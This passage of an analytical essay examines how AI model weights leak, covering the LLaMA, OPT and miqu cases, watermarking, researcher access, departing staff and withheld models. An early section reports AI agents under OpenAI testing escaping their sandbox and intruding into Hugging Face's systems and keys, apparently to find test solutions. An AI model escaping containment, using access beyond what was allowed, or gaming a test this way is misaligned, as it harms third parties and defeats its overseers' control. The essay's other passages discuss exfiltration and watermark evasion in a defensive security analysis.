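A laboratory that stores a private model with Hugging Face also depends on that company's security. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. It suspected that intruders had reached some of the secrets users stored there, and it revoked a number of tokens, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. Those users could have lost their tokens without making any mistake.

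A more extensive intrusion took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal data sets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

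Hugging Face later gave a fuller answer, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five data sets that seemed to be connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models or data sets were affected. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* adds that the agents did not reach the site's main production database. It is unclear whether the five data sets were private, but by Hugging Face's account the agents did not take any customer's private model.

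The intrusion went well beyond those five data sets. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists an internal database, production systems and a few repositories of program code. Hugging Face's defences blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained one file containing 136 keys. Investigators found no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, but Dubach cautions that this does not prove that nothing left the company.

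The agents were apparently looking for test solutions, and the customer data they accessed seemed to match that goal. An intruder with the same access who wanted unreleased weights would have searched for different files. The absence of a known model theft may therefore owe as much to the agents' goal as to Hugging Face's defences, so it is limited evidence that private models are safe.

A Hugging Face breach cannot directly expose a model that a laboratory keeps only on its own servers. Staff who publish through the platform every week may find it natural to keep unfinished or withheld models there too, but a laboratory can forbid that and still publish.

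### Publishing widely while restricting files

Wide internal access and wide publication are separate choices. Meta says in its 2023 document that its projects range from open research on public data to proprietary models for consumer products, and that it secures its computing systems according to each project's sensitivity. Under this arrangement, a researcher could publish several papers a year without an account on the servers that hold a withheld model.

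A company can also publish nothing from a project and still give too many employees access to it. The "open borders" memo came from Facebook's advertising business, and Baig's allegations concern WhatsApp. Neither business routinely published its users' data, so if access there was as wide as the engineers and Baig describe, FAIR's practice of publishing research probably did not cause it.

How a company manages access would be a better warning sign than how many papers it publishes. Critics could reply that open research and wide internal access both come from a company-wide preference for trust and speed, and the memo's reference to "open culture" gives that idea some support. But a secretive company with the same preference would have the same weakness.

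Release tools are harder to separate from publication, because every release needs some route from the laboratory to the public. Meta said in 2023 that it had released more than a thousand models and frameworks over the previous decade, or roughly 100 a year. If each release had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing private files, again an invented figure, the chance of at least one such accident in a year would be about 9.5 percent. If the laboratory stored its withheld model separately, so that only one accident in twenty could reach it, the yearly risk to that model would fall to about 0.5 percent. Separate storage can therefore remove most of the risk that frequent publication adds, as long as someone regularly checks that the public links open only the public files.

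## Does sharing a model with academics and partners let it escape?

Separate storage protects only the copies the developer keeps, not those it sends to universities or customers. A laboratory that believes in open science has a particular reason to send copies out, because outsiders can study a model more thoroughly if they have the file. Meta shared two large language models this way, on nearly identical terms. LLaMA leaked to the public within about a week, while OPT-175B seems never to have leaked on that scale.

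### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta presented the release as part of its commitment to open science, arguing that small but capable models would help researchers without large computing budgets. Academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights. Meta would decide case by case, and the licence allowed only noncommercial use.

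About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download a file in pieces from one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to Thursday evening, 2 March, and says a user called "llamanon" shared the smallest and largest versions. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. An engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones told The Verge that they matched.

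Most of what outsiders know about the source comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the model. He published a transcript of his interview with The Verge under the name shawwn (2023). While downloading the torrent, he found that it included the link Meta had sent the leaker and that the link still worked. He downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second and told everyone how to do the same. Meta closed the link within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put his own copy on a commercial storage service.

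Meta closed the link in two hours, which was quick but still far too slow to prevent copying. If the files used two bytes per parameter, as is common, the four models came to about 236 gigabytes, which one person could have downloaded in 18 minutes at Presser's speed.

Presser doubted that a Meta employee had leaked the model. He thought the leaker was an outsider Meta had approved, and that Meta could identify this person by checking the link against its records. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That could mean an approved researcher passed the file on, or someone obtained approval under false pretences. Neither Presser's account nor Meta's statement establishes that the leaker was an academic.

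Meta asked GitHub to remove a copy of the model, calling it an unauthorised distribution of its property. The company also defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reports that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on behalf of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. They considered the leak predictable and the protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop the model from spreading. They also asked whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own systems. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source* reports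 that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting.

The critics have a fair point that an application form and a licence kept LLaMA exclusive for only about a week. But if Presser is right, the weights leaked after Meta had sent them outside the company, not through a break-in or a disloyal employee. The leak is then evidence about gated access, not about how well Meta guards a file that it keeps to itself. Meta also was not trying very hard to keep LLaMA scarce, since it wanted researchers around the world to have it and openly released its successor, Llama 2, later that year.

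Some people suspected that Meta wanted LLaMA to leak so that it could publish the model without taking responsibility for it. Meta's takedown requests are only weak evidence against this, because a company could send them for appearances. If the suspicion were correct, the leak would not be a security failure.

### Why OPT-175B did not spread in the same way

In May 2022, almost ten months before LLaMA, Meta had tried the same arrangement with OPT-175B, a model with as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the same kinds of organisation could apply for access as with LLaMA later, also under a noncommercial licence. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that the model's performance was roughly comparable to GPT-3's. They published the smaller models in the family, the code and a logbook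 of the training run for anyone to use.

Early on, an anonymous commenter on Hacker News called a leak of OPT-175B inevitable. But when LLaMA appeared on 4chan ten months later, Vice described that as the first time a large technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Vice's reporters evidently knew of no earlier leak of OPT-175B.

One sign suggests that a copy of OPT-175B did get out. On a Hugging Face page called *OPT 175B NumPy*, a user describes converting the model's weights to another format on personal hardware and names a program for running it. The user may have been an approved recipient, and may have had Meta's permission to share the result. If not, OPT-175B leaked too, but attracted little attention. It is therefore safer to say that the model never had a well-known leak than that it never leaked.

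A smaller number of recipients would not explain well why OPT-175B didn't leak. By 26 July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model, and Meta (2022) had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. If each of the 668 had an independent 1 percent chance of posting the model publicly, the chance that none of them did would be only about 0.1 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the absence of a leak among 668 recipients suggests that each one's chance was below about 0.45 percent.

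Meta approved about 56 OPT recipients a week on average. If it approved LLaMA recipients at the same pace and each had the upper limit of a 0.45 percent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak from the first week's recipients would be about 22 percent. The LLaMA leak could therefore have been bad luck. But Meta has not said how many people it approved for LLaMA, and it seems at least as likely that LLaMA recipients had more reason to leak.

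Better screening could also have helped. Meta checked every OPT request by hand and favoured applicants who had published before, wrote from an institutional address and explained their plans in detail. It also promised case-by-case decisions for LLaMA, so it is unclear whether the screening became looser.

Size is a more convincing explanation. Running OPT-175B required more than 350 gigabytes of graphics processor memory, according to Alpa, a project that built software for running large models. Meta's own code used 16 graphics processors. A hobbyist who downloaded the file could do little with it. By contrast, *Runaway LLaMA*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes people running the largest LLaMA model on a single data-centre processor and the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. Meta claimed that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on many tests,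 although it had less than a thirteenth as many parameters.

The public also had less reason to want OPT-175B. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models or use OPT-175B through Alpa's website, which offered *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation*. BigScience, a research collaboration, was already planning to publish very large language models. By contrast, LLaMA appeared soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people wanted something similar on their own computers. The 4,500 requests for OPT-175B show that researchers were interested in it, but most researchers have an employer and a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason not to leak a model.

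The size of OPT-175B and limited public demand for it probably explain the absence of a known leak better than the number of recipients does. OPT-175B is therefore a poor precedent for sharing a valuable model, because size does not deter a company or a state, and neither would announce that it had a copy.

### The miqu leak

Mistral lost control of a model through a customer. On about 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. People soon noticed that it expected prompts in the format Mistral used, and some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its parameters with less precision, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper hardware.

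Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that miqu was his company's model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantised and watermarked, and it came from an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers. Though the model was old, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests. In one test it beat every model except GPT-4.

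Mensch left a joking comment suggesting that the poster might credit Mistral, and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. He also said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so this was another loosely held model.

The miqu leak shows that academics are not the only risky recipients. Mistral shared the model to win business, and a customer's employee leaked it. A secretive developer that supplies weights to customers or cloud providers takes the same kind of risk. An open culture may increase the number of recipients, because a laboratory that wants outsiders to check and extend its work has reason to approve hundreds of research groups, not just a few firms.

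### Tracing a copy with a watermark

Mistral had watermarked its model by hiding a mark in the file. To mark each recipient's copy differently, a developer can change a few parameters in a unique pattern, by amounts too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. If a copy appears online, the developer can use the pattern to identify whose it was. Ten parameters, each either changed or left alone, give 2^10 or 1,024 patterns, enough to tell all 668 OPT recipients apart.

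Ten marks would be easy to destroy, though. Hacker News commenters described several attacks when they discussed how Meta might mark OPT-175B. A leaker could add small random changes to the whole file or train the model a little further. Two recipients could compare their copies and find where they differ. A developer can respond by spreading the pattern over a million parameters, so that much of it survives. Quantising also alters every parameter slightly, so a mark has to be strong enough to survive rounding.

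Even a watermark that survives can only show which copy leaked, so if an intruder stole the file from a university, the watermark would point to the university. Mensch knew that a customer's employee had leaked miqu, but he did not say whether he learned this from the watermark. Meta could probably trace the LLaMA leak without a watermark, because the leaker had included a personal download link. A more careful leaker would leave out the link, but would find a good watermark much harder to remove.

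A watermark does not let the developer take back a leaked copy. By the time Mistral recognised its model, other people had downloaded it, and at least one had published a version converted back from the compressed format. Watermarks can still protect a model if recipients expect to be caught and punished for leaking it. Mensch's joking response will not have deterred anyone, and Meta's statement did not identify its leaker. To deter leaks, a developer would have to make clear in advance that it will sue or cut off anyone whose copy appears online. Even that would not deter a thief who has broken into a recipient's computer.

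### Why each recipient weakens control

Meta and Mistral have shared weights with outsiders, as have OpenAI, which gave GPT-2 to research partners, and Google DeepMind, which shared AlphaFold 3. In every such arrangement, the developer cannot see the recipient's machines, so it doesn't know how many students have accounts on the server, whether one of them has copied the file to a laptop, or whether an intruder is already inside. The developer can watch for large transfers on its own systems and remove people's access when they leave, but it has to trust a university to do the same.

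The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, just as it does with the number of staff. If each recipient had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the model publicly, an invented figure but well within the limit that OPT's record suggests, 668 recipients would give about a 49 percent chance of at least one public leak. One recipient may also be a whole department or company where many people can copy the file, and an attacker can target whichever of them has the weakest security.

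A licence does little to prevent a leak. The developer can enforce it only after somebody has broken it. A court can then award damages or order one person to delete a file, but it cannot get every copy deleted. GitHub took down at least one copy of LLaMA, but the torrent remained available.

Licences work best on people who are unlikely to do harm. Researchers at Stanford University built a version of LLaMA called Alpaca and held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Meanwhile, a 4chan user turned LLaMA into a chatbot that others prompted to produce hate speech, and he said he had downloaded the model legitimately. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the public but available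 to any malicious person who looked for it.

Leaks can also make developers less willing to share. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the LLaMA leak would probably damage trust between companies and academics. A laboratory with an open culture has more to lose from that damage than one that never shared its models.

### Working together without handing over the file

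The simplest alternative is API access. In a 2025 comparison of four leading models, Solaiman and colleagues found that researchers could download Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, but could use GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only through a service run by someone else. API access is also much cheaper for many researchers. At the prices they list, an experiment that sends 100 million tokens to a model and receives 10 million back costs $450 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1,300 with GPT-4. Buying the processors to run DeepSeek v3 costs at least $256,000.

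In exchange for this convenience, researchers give up control over the experiment. The developer can see whatever they send and can change the model without telling them, so they may not be able to repeat a result. When Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3, they could reach GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API. On one test of recognising hate speech, OPT scored 0.759 and GPT-3 scored 0.354, where 1 is perfect. They suspected that OPT had benefited from training on unmoderated social media, but also that the API might include safety controls that were not part of the original GPT-3. They could not check this without the weights. They were also unable to reproduce OpenAI's published results on a reading test.

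Some research is almost impossible through an ordinary API. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that auditors who see only a model's answers tend to do shallow work and can miss inputs that make it misbehave. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its gradients, which measure how the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. An API could supply some of this information, but the more it exposes, the more an attacker can learn about the model.

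A developer can instead let researchers work on its own machines. They send in their code, and the developer runs it with access to the weights and returns only the results. This resembles the restricted environment that the senators asked Meta about. It gives researchers much deeper access than a chat interface and spares them the cost of hardware. But the developer must pay for the computing, and it can see researchers' unpublished ideas and end a project whose findings it dislikes.

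The developer also has to check what researchers export, because a dishonest one could hide pieces of the weights among the results. Suppose the developer limits each project to exporting one gigabyte a day. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, so it would take almost a year to smuggle out. A copy compressed to a quarter of that size would take about three months, which still gives the developer time to notice.

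The same limit would also hinder honest researchers. OPT-175B has 96 layers, and each produces 12,288 numbers for every token. Recording all of them at two bytes each takes about 2.4 megabytes per token, so a researcher would use up the daily gigabyte on roughly 420 tokens, perhaps a page of text. Researchers could avoid this by analysing the recordings on the developer's machines and taking out only their conclusions, but they would then depend on the developer for every step.

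Volkov and colleagues suggest two physical measures. One is a locked-down laptop that does little except connect to the developer's research system. It has no working USB port, printer connection or external display, so someone trying to steal the weights could take only what they could read on the screen. The developer could also watch for unusual behaviour and lock the laptop remotely. This is fairly convenient because the researcher can work from anywhere, but they could still photograph the screen.

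The stricter measure is a secure reading room like those used for classified documents. Visitors hand in their phones, guards control the door, and shielding blocks radio signals. Inside, an auditor has full access to the model. Volkov and colleagues think such rooms could be worth the money if developers put them in universities and cities with many AI researchers, but they leave detailed costing for later. They also leave open whether working there would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. The rooms would not stop visitors from remembering algorithmic insights.

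Reading rooms might suit a dozen auditors, but they are unlikely to suit 668 organisations in 49 countries. A laboratory that wants so many outsiders to study a withheld model could give most of them API access and let a smaller group work on the laboratory's machines. It could also publish smaller models trained on the same data, as the OPT release did, for anyone to examine. The smaller models may lack some of the large model's abilities. Publishing them with the code and logbook would also make it easier for others to reproduce the large model independently, but no outsider would receive the withheld weights.

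## What does a developer lose when its researchers move on?

When researchers leave a developer that keeps its weights in-house, they still take their skills and their memory of what worked and what failed, which the developer cannot recover. But they cannot take weights, source code or long documents without copying them, and the developer can forbid copying, monitor for it and sue over it.

### Why know-how travels more easily than weights

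Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights using six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it. The table also applies them to a weights file.

| Property | Know-how, such as a training recipe | A weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Often hundreds of gigabytes or more |
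| Access | Engineers often have to understand it to use it | Most staff can use the model without copying the file |
| Medium | Code, documents, slides and memory | A file that can stay on a few servers |
| Observability | Outsiders can sometimes infer it from the model's speed or answers | Ordinary queries reveal very little of it |
| Transferability | Often improves many later models | Provides one model, which the holder can adapt |
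| Shelf life | Lasts until others discover it or find something better | Commercial value fades, but dangerous abilities remain |

The size of a secret matters most when a researcher changes jobs. They can easily remember a short insight, but memorising the 65 billion parameters of the largest LLaMA model would take about 2,000 years at one per second without sleep.

Anyone who wants a complete training system also has to copy files, because nobody remembers tens of thousands of lines of code. But a few core techniques can be valuable on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained its core techniques before publication could have made their own language models much more useful.

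A researcher's memory of what failed is also valuable to a rival. Suppose, in an invented example, that a laboratory tried ten designs at $1 million each and only one worked. A rival testing the same ten in random order would need 5.5 attempts on average to find it. A new employee who remembers which design worked would reduce that to one attempt, saving the rival $4.5 million on average, even without bringing any files.

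### From Meta to Mistral

Meta's first LLaMA paper, which appeared in February 2023, had 14 authors, including Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. That spring the two founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind. In September Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B. In the company's own tests it beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had almost twice as many parameters.

People who had helped train LLaMA produced another strong language model within about five months of starting Mistral. Their experience must have helped, but it is hard to tell how much, because Meta had published LLaMA's design, data sources and main training settings for anyone to read. Mistral also had Mensch's experience from DeepMind and enough money to rent hardware.

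The move is not evidence that Meta failed to protect a file. No one has publicly accused the founders of copying anything, and they had little reason to, since LLaMA was already circulating online when they started and Meta openly released Llama 2 that July. Even if Meta had kept LLaMA private, Lample and Lacroix could have left with the same knowledge while the weights stayed on Meta's servers.

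### Files copied from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics processors run AI tasks efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. He copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors put the total at more than 500 files in that indictment. They raised it to more than 1,000 in a second indictment, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

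Google had many of the usual defences. It logged transfers to outside storage services, used a system to detect data loss and restricted these secrets to staff whose jobs involved them. But it did not confront Ding until December 2023, after he uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything.

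Google found the earlier uploads around 29 December, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of his own start-up. This was 19 months after the first upload, and Ding had already resigned. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

The stolen documents described Google's AI chips, the software that lets them communicate and the system that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that the documents ran to more than 2,000 pages and lists no model weights among the trade secrets.

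In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the crime.

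Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft in August as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If so, even a disorganised employee could take documents from a well-resourced company for almost a year. But the employee's method would not have worked for model weights. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about 6 megabytes, while the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, more than 20,000 times as much.

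### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its Grok models and had access to components across all of its technology, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

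On 1 August, his last day, Li certified in writing that he had returned all company documents. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of security logs. It also says he admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files and tried to hide it, and that he had changed the password of the account holding them.

These are one side's claims. The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets but describes what Li allegedly took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies", so it is unclear whether he took any weights. In September 2025 his lawyer accepted that a judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Such an order protects a claimant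 while a case continues and does not decide whether the allegations are true.

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had identified no misconduct by OpenAI and had pointed instead to eight employees who moved there at around the same time, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported.

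In June Lin dismissed a revised version of xAI's lawsuit for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Lin also held that asking a new employee about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A company can therefore ask staff hired from a rival about their experience without necessarily breaking the law.

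Google publishes a lot of AI research, and xAI has released the weights of older Grok models, but both kept the technology in these disputes secret. So open laboratories aren't the only ones whose employees copy files before leaving. Two cases can't show whether this happens more often at closed laboratories, though, because a secretive company has more secrets to steal and more reason to sue.

### How often researchers leave

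If researchers left open laboratories more often, those laboratories would have more chances to lose something. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Meta had the most open research culture of the four and kept the smallest share of its recruits, but OpenAI, which published much less, did only slightly better. The Meta figure is also a poor guide to FAIR, which is a small part of a very large company.

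Reports from 2026 describe a wave of departures from Google DeepMind but give no rates for comparison. Most of the original Llama authors left quickly, but that was an extreme case involving a single team in great demand.

Even a real difference in turnover would change the risk of know-how leaving less than one might expect. Suppose five people know a secret recipe, and each has an 80 percent chance of staying for two years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If each has a 64 percent chance of staying, the chance that at least one leaves is about 89 percent. With 20 people, it is about 99 percent or higher in both cases. Since one person can remember a short recipe, a developer should expect it to reach another company eventually.

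### Non-compete agreements

An employer might try to delay this loss with a non-compete agreement, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. In California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, such promises are almost always unenforceable. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions concern owners who sell or leave a business. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to allow narrower restrictions on employees, and since 2024 the law has expressly covered agreements signed in other states.

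Non-competes are more useful to employers elsewhere. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year. A year's delay can matter because some of what the researcher knew will by then be common knowledge or out of date. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to match a given model falls to about 35 percent of its original level in a year.

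Lample and Lacroix worked for Meta in Paris, so California's ban on non-competes does not explain why they could leave to co-found Mistral. French law allows non-competes if they are limited and the employer pays the employee for them. A non-compete does little to protect model weights in any country, because someone on a year's paid leave can still pass on a file they copied earlier.

### Trade-secret law

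California employers can still require confidentiality and sue over stolen trade secrets. Under the federal definition that xAI quotes in its complaint, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* argues that the weights of leading models and private training methods comfortably qualify.

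A published method does not qualify as a trade secret, but publishing it does not remove protection from unpublished weights. Careless handling of the weights might remove that protection. A laboratory that let hundreds of people copy the file and kept no record of the copies would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. An open laboratory therefore has a legal reason, as well as a security reason, to restrict access to the one model it withholds.

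The law can also protect a secret that someone has memorised, but the owner will struggle to prove that that person used it. Federal trade-secret law does not let a judge block a new job merely because of what the employee knows. California courts reject the argument that certain jobs will inevitably lead someone to reveal a former employer's secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that if xAI's suit against OpenAI had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the stolen secrets. Proof should be easier with copied weights, since an expert with access to both files could compare them.

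Punishment may deter some people, but not everyone. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before leaving and later worked for Uber. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing a trade secret and called it the biggest such crime he had ever seen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Despite that well-known prosecution, Ding copied files from Google the following year.

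### Why exit procedures come too late

Starting at the second of RAND's five levels, departing staff promptly lose all access, return their devices and confirm that they have deleted company data from personal accounts. The employer also reminds them of their confidentiality agreements. These steps prevent former employees from logging in months later, but they cannot undo copying done before they left.

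Ending access on the day of resignation would not have prevented the main losses in either case. Ding began uploading files 19 months before he resigned, and Li allegedly copied files three days before he did. Both men signed statements saying they had kept nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ding's 2025 indictment as an example of the risk from former employees, but the indictment concerns files he copied while Google still employed him.

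Controls during employment are therefore more useful. At the third level of the RAND benchmark, developers ban personal devices from AI research, restrict removable drives and use software to look for unusual behaviour by staff. The fourth level adds compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that colleagues may notice irregularities when the usual person is away. Dividing the work also helps, because someone who has seen only part of a project can take only that part. Li's access across xAI's technology was probably hard to avoid in a company with about 20 engineers, but a large laboratory can avoid giving one person such broad access.

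Regular log reviews seem to have helped xAI, which found the alleged copying in 17 days. That may be soon enough to stop a rival from using stolen code, but not to stop someone who took model weights from publishing them, so the developer has to block the transfer itself.

### Does publishing methods make poaching pointless?

Supporters of openness can reply that a laboratory that publishes its methods gives rivals less reason to poach its staff. If a training recipe is in a paper, nobody needs to hire its inventor to learn it. Meta even published the logbook of OPT's training run, in which researchers recorded much of what went wrong. But publishing gives the recipe away, so it protects the laboratory only from having to compete for the people who know it.

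Mistral's early history also suggests that a paper does not replace the researchers who wrote it. In June 2023, investors put €105 million into the company, which was only weeks old and had no product. They could have hired other engineers to read the LLaMA paper, but evidently thought its authors at Mistral were worth more. A paper rarely contains everything its authors learned, such as how to recognise early that a training run is going wrong.

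The reply is weakest when a laboratory also keeps the withheld model's methods secret. Rivals can then read about everything except the model they most want to understand, so they have a strong reason to approach the people who built it. The laboratory could publish the methods and withhold only the weights, but that would make the model easier for others to reproduce independently.

Publishing research also leaves the weights as valuable to a thief as before. A rival that has read every paper still has to pay for its own training run. A copy of the weights would save it that expense, so it still has a reason to bribe an employee who is about to leave.

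## Which open-leaning organisations have kept a model closed?

Four organisations that normally shared their research have withheld five models between them. Each organisation announced a model, described what it could do and declined to publish the weights. This has given rivals an opportunity to take a withheld model, and they have a motive to do so even when the laboratory publishes its methods.

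### GPT-2

When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, it strongly encouraged its researchers to publish. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about eight million web pages. It published a paper and the smallest of the four versions but withheld the largest, because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam.

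OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages, so it could look for misuse of each one before publishing the next. The second version came out in May, the third on 20 August and the largest on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Well before November, OpenAI shared the largest model with outside research partners under a legal agreement. In August it said it was working with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The Cornell group asked people how credible they found text from the different versions. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10 and the third version 6.72. So by late August, OpenAI was holding back a model only slightly more convincing than one anyone could download.

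Neither OpenAI nor its partners are known to have leaked the file, but outsiders built their own versions without it. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a version with 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, and his tests then showed that his model was much weaker than the original. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently graduated from Brown University, published a better one, OpenGPT-2.

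OpenAI had kept its training text private but had explained that it used web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Gokaslan and Cohen collected pages in the same way and estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on standard tests. OpenAI's model therefore had a public competitor after 189 days, while its own file stayed private for another 75. OpenAI also said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

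### Grover

Gokaslan and Cohen adapted their code from Grover, another withheld model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had built Grover to study machine-written fake news. It can write an article to fit a given headline, author and newspaper. Zellers and colleagues described it in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* in May 2019.

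In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published the code and smaller versions of Grover, a model that generates and detects fake news, but asked other researchers to apply for the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On 17 September, 111 days after the Grover paper appeared, they dropped the application requirement and let anyone download the model.

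The researchers were worried that Grover would be misused, but their results also gave them a reason to release it, because having the model would help people detect the articles it wrote. The best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones 73 percent of the time, while a detector built from Grover could do so 92 percent of the time.

Grover is a weak test of security. Its largest version cost about $25,000 to train, and the public had to apply for access to it for less than four months. There is no known leak, and little sign that anyone tried hard to get the model. Nobody needed to reproduce Grover exactly either, because OpenGPT-2, a language model of the same size, was released to the public 85 days after the Grover paper. It was built with much of the same code but trained on more varied text.

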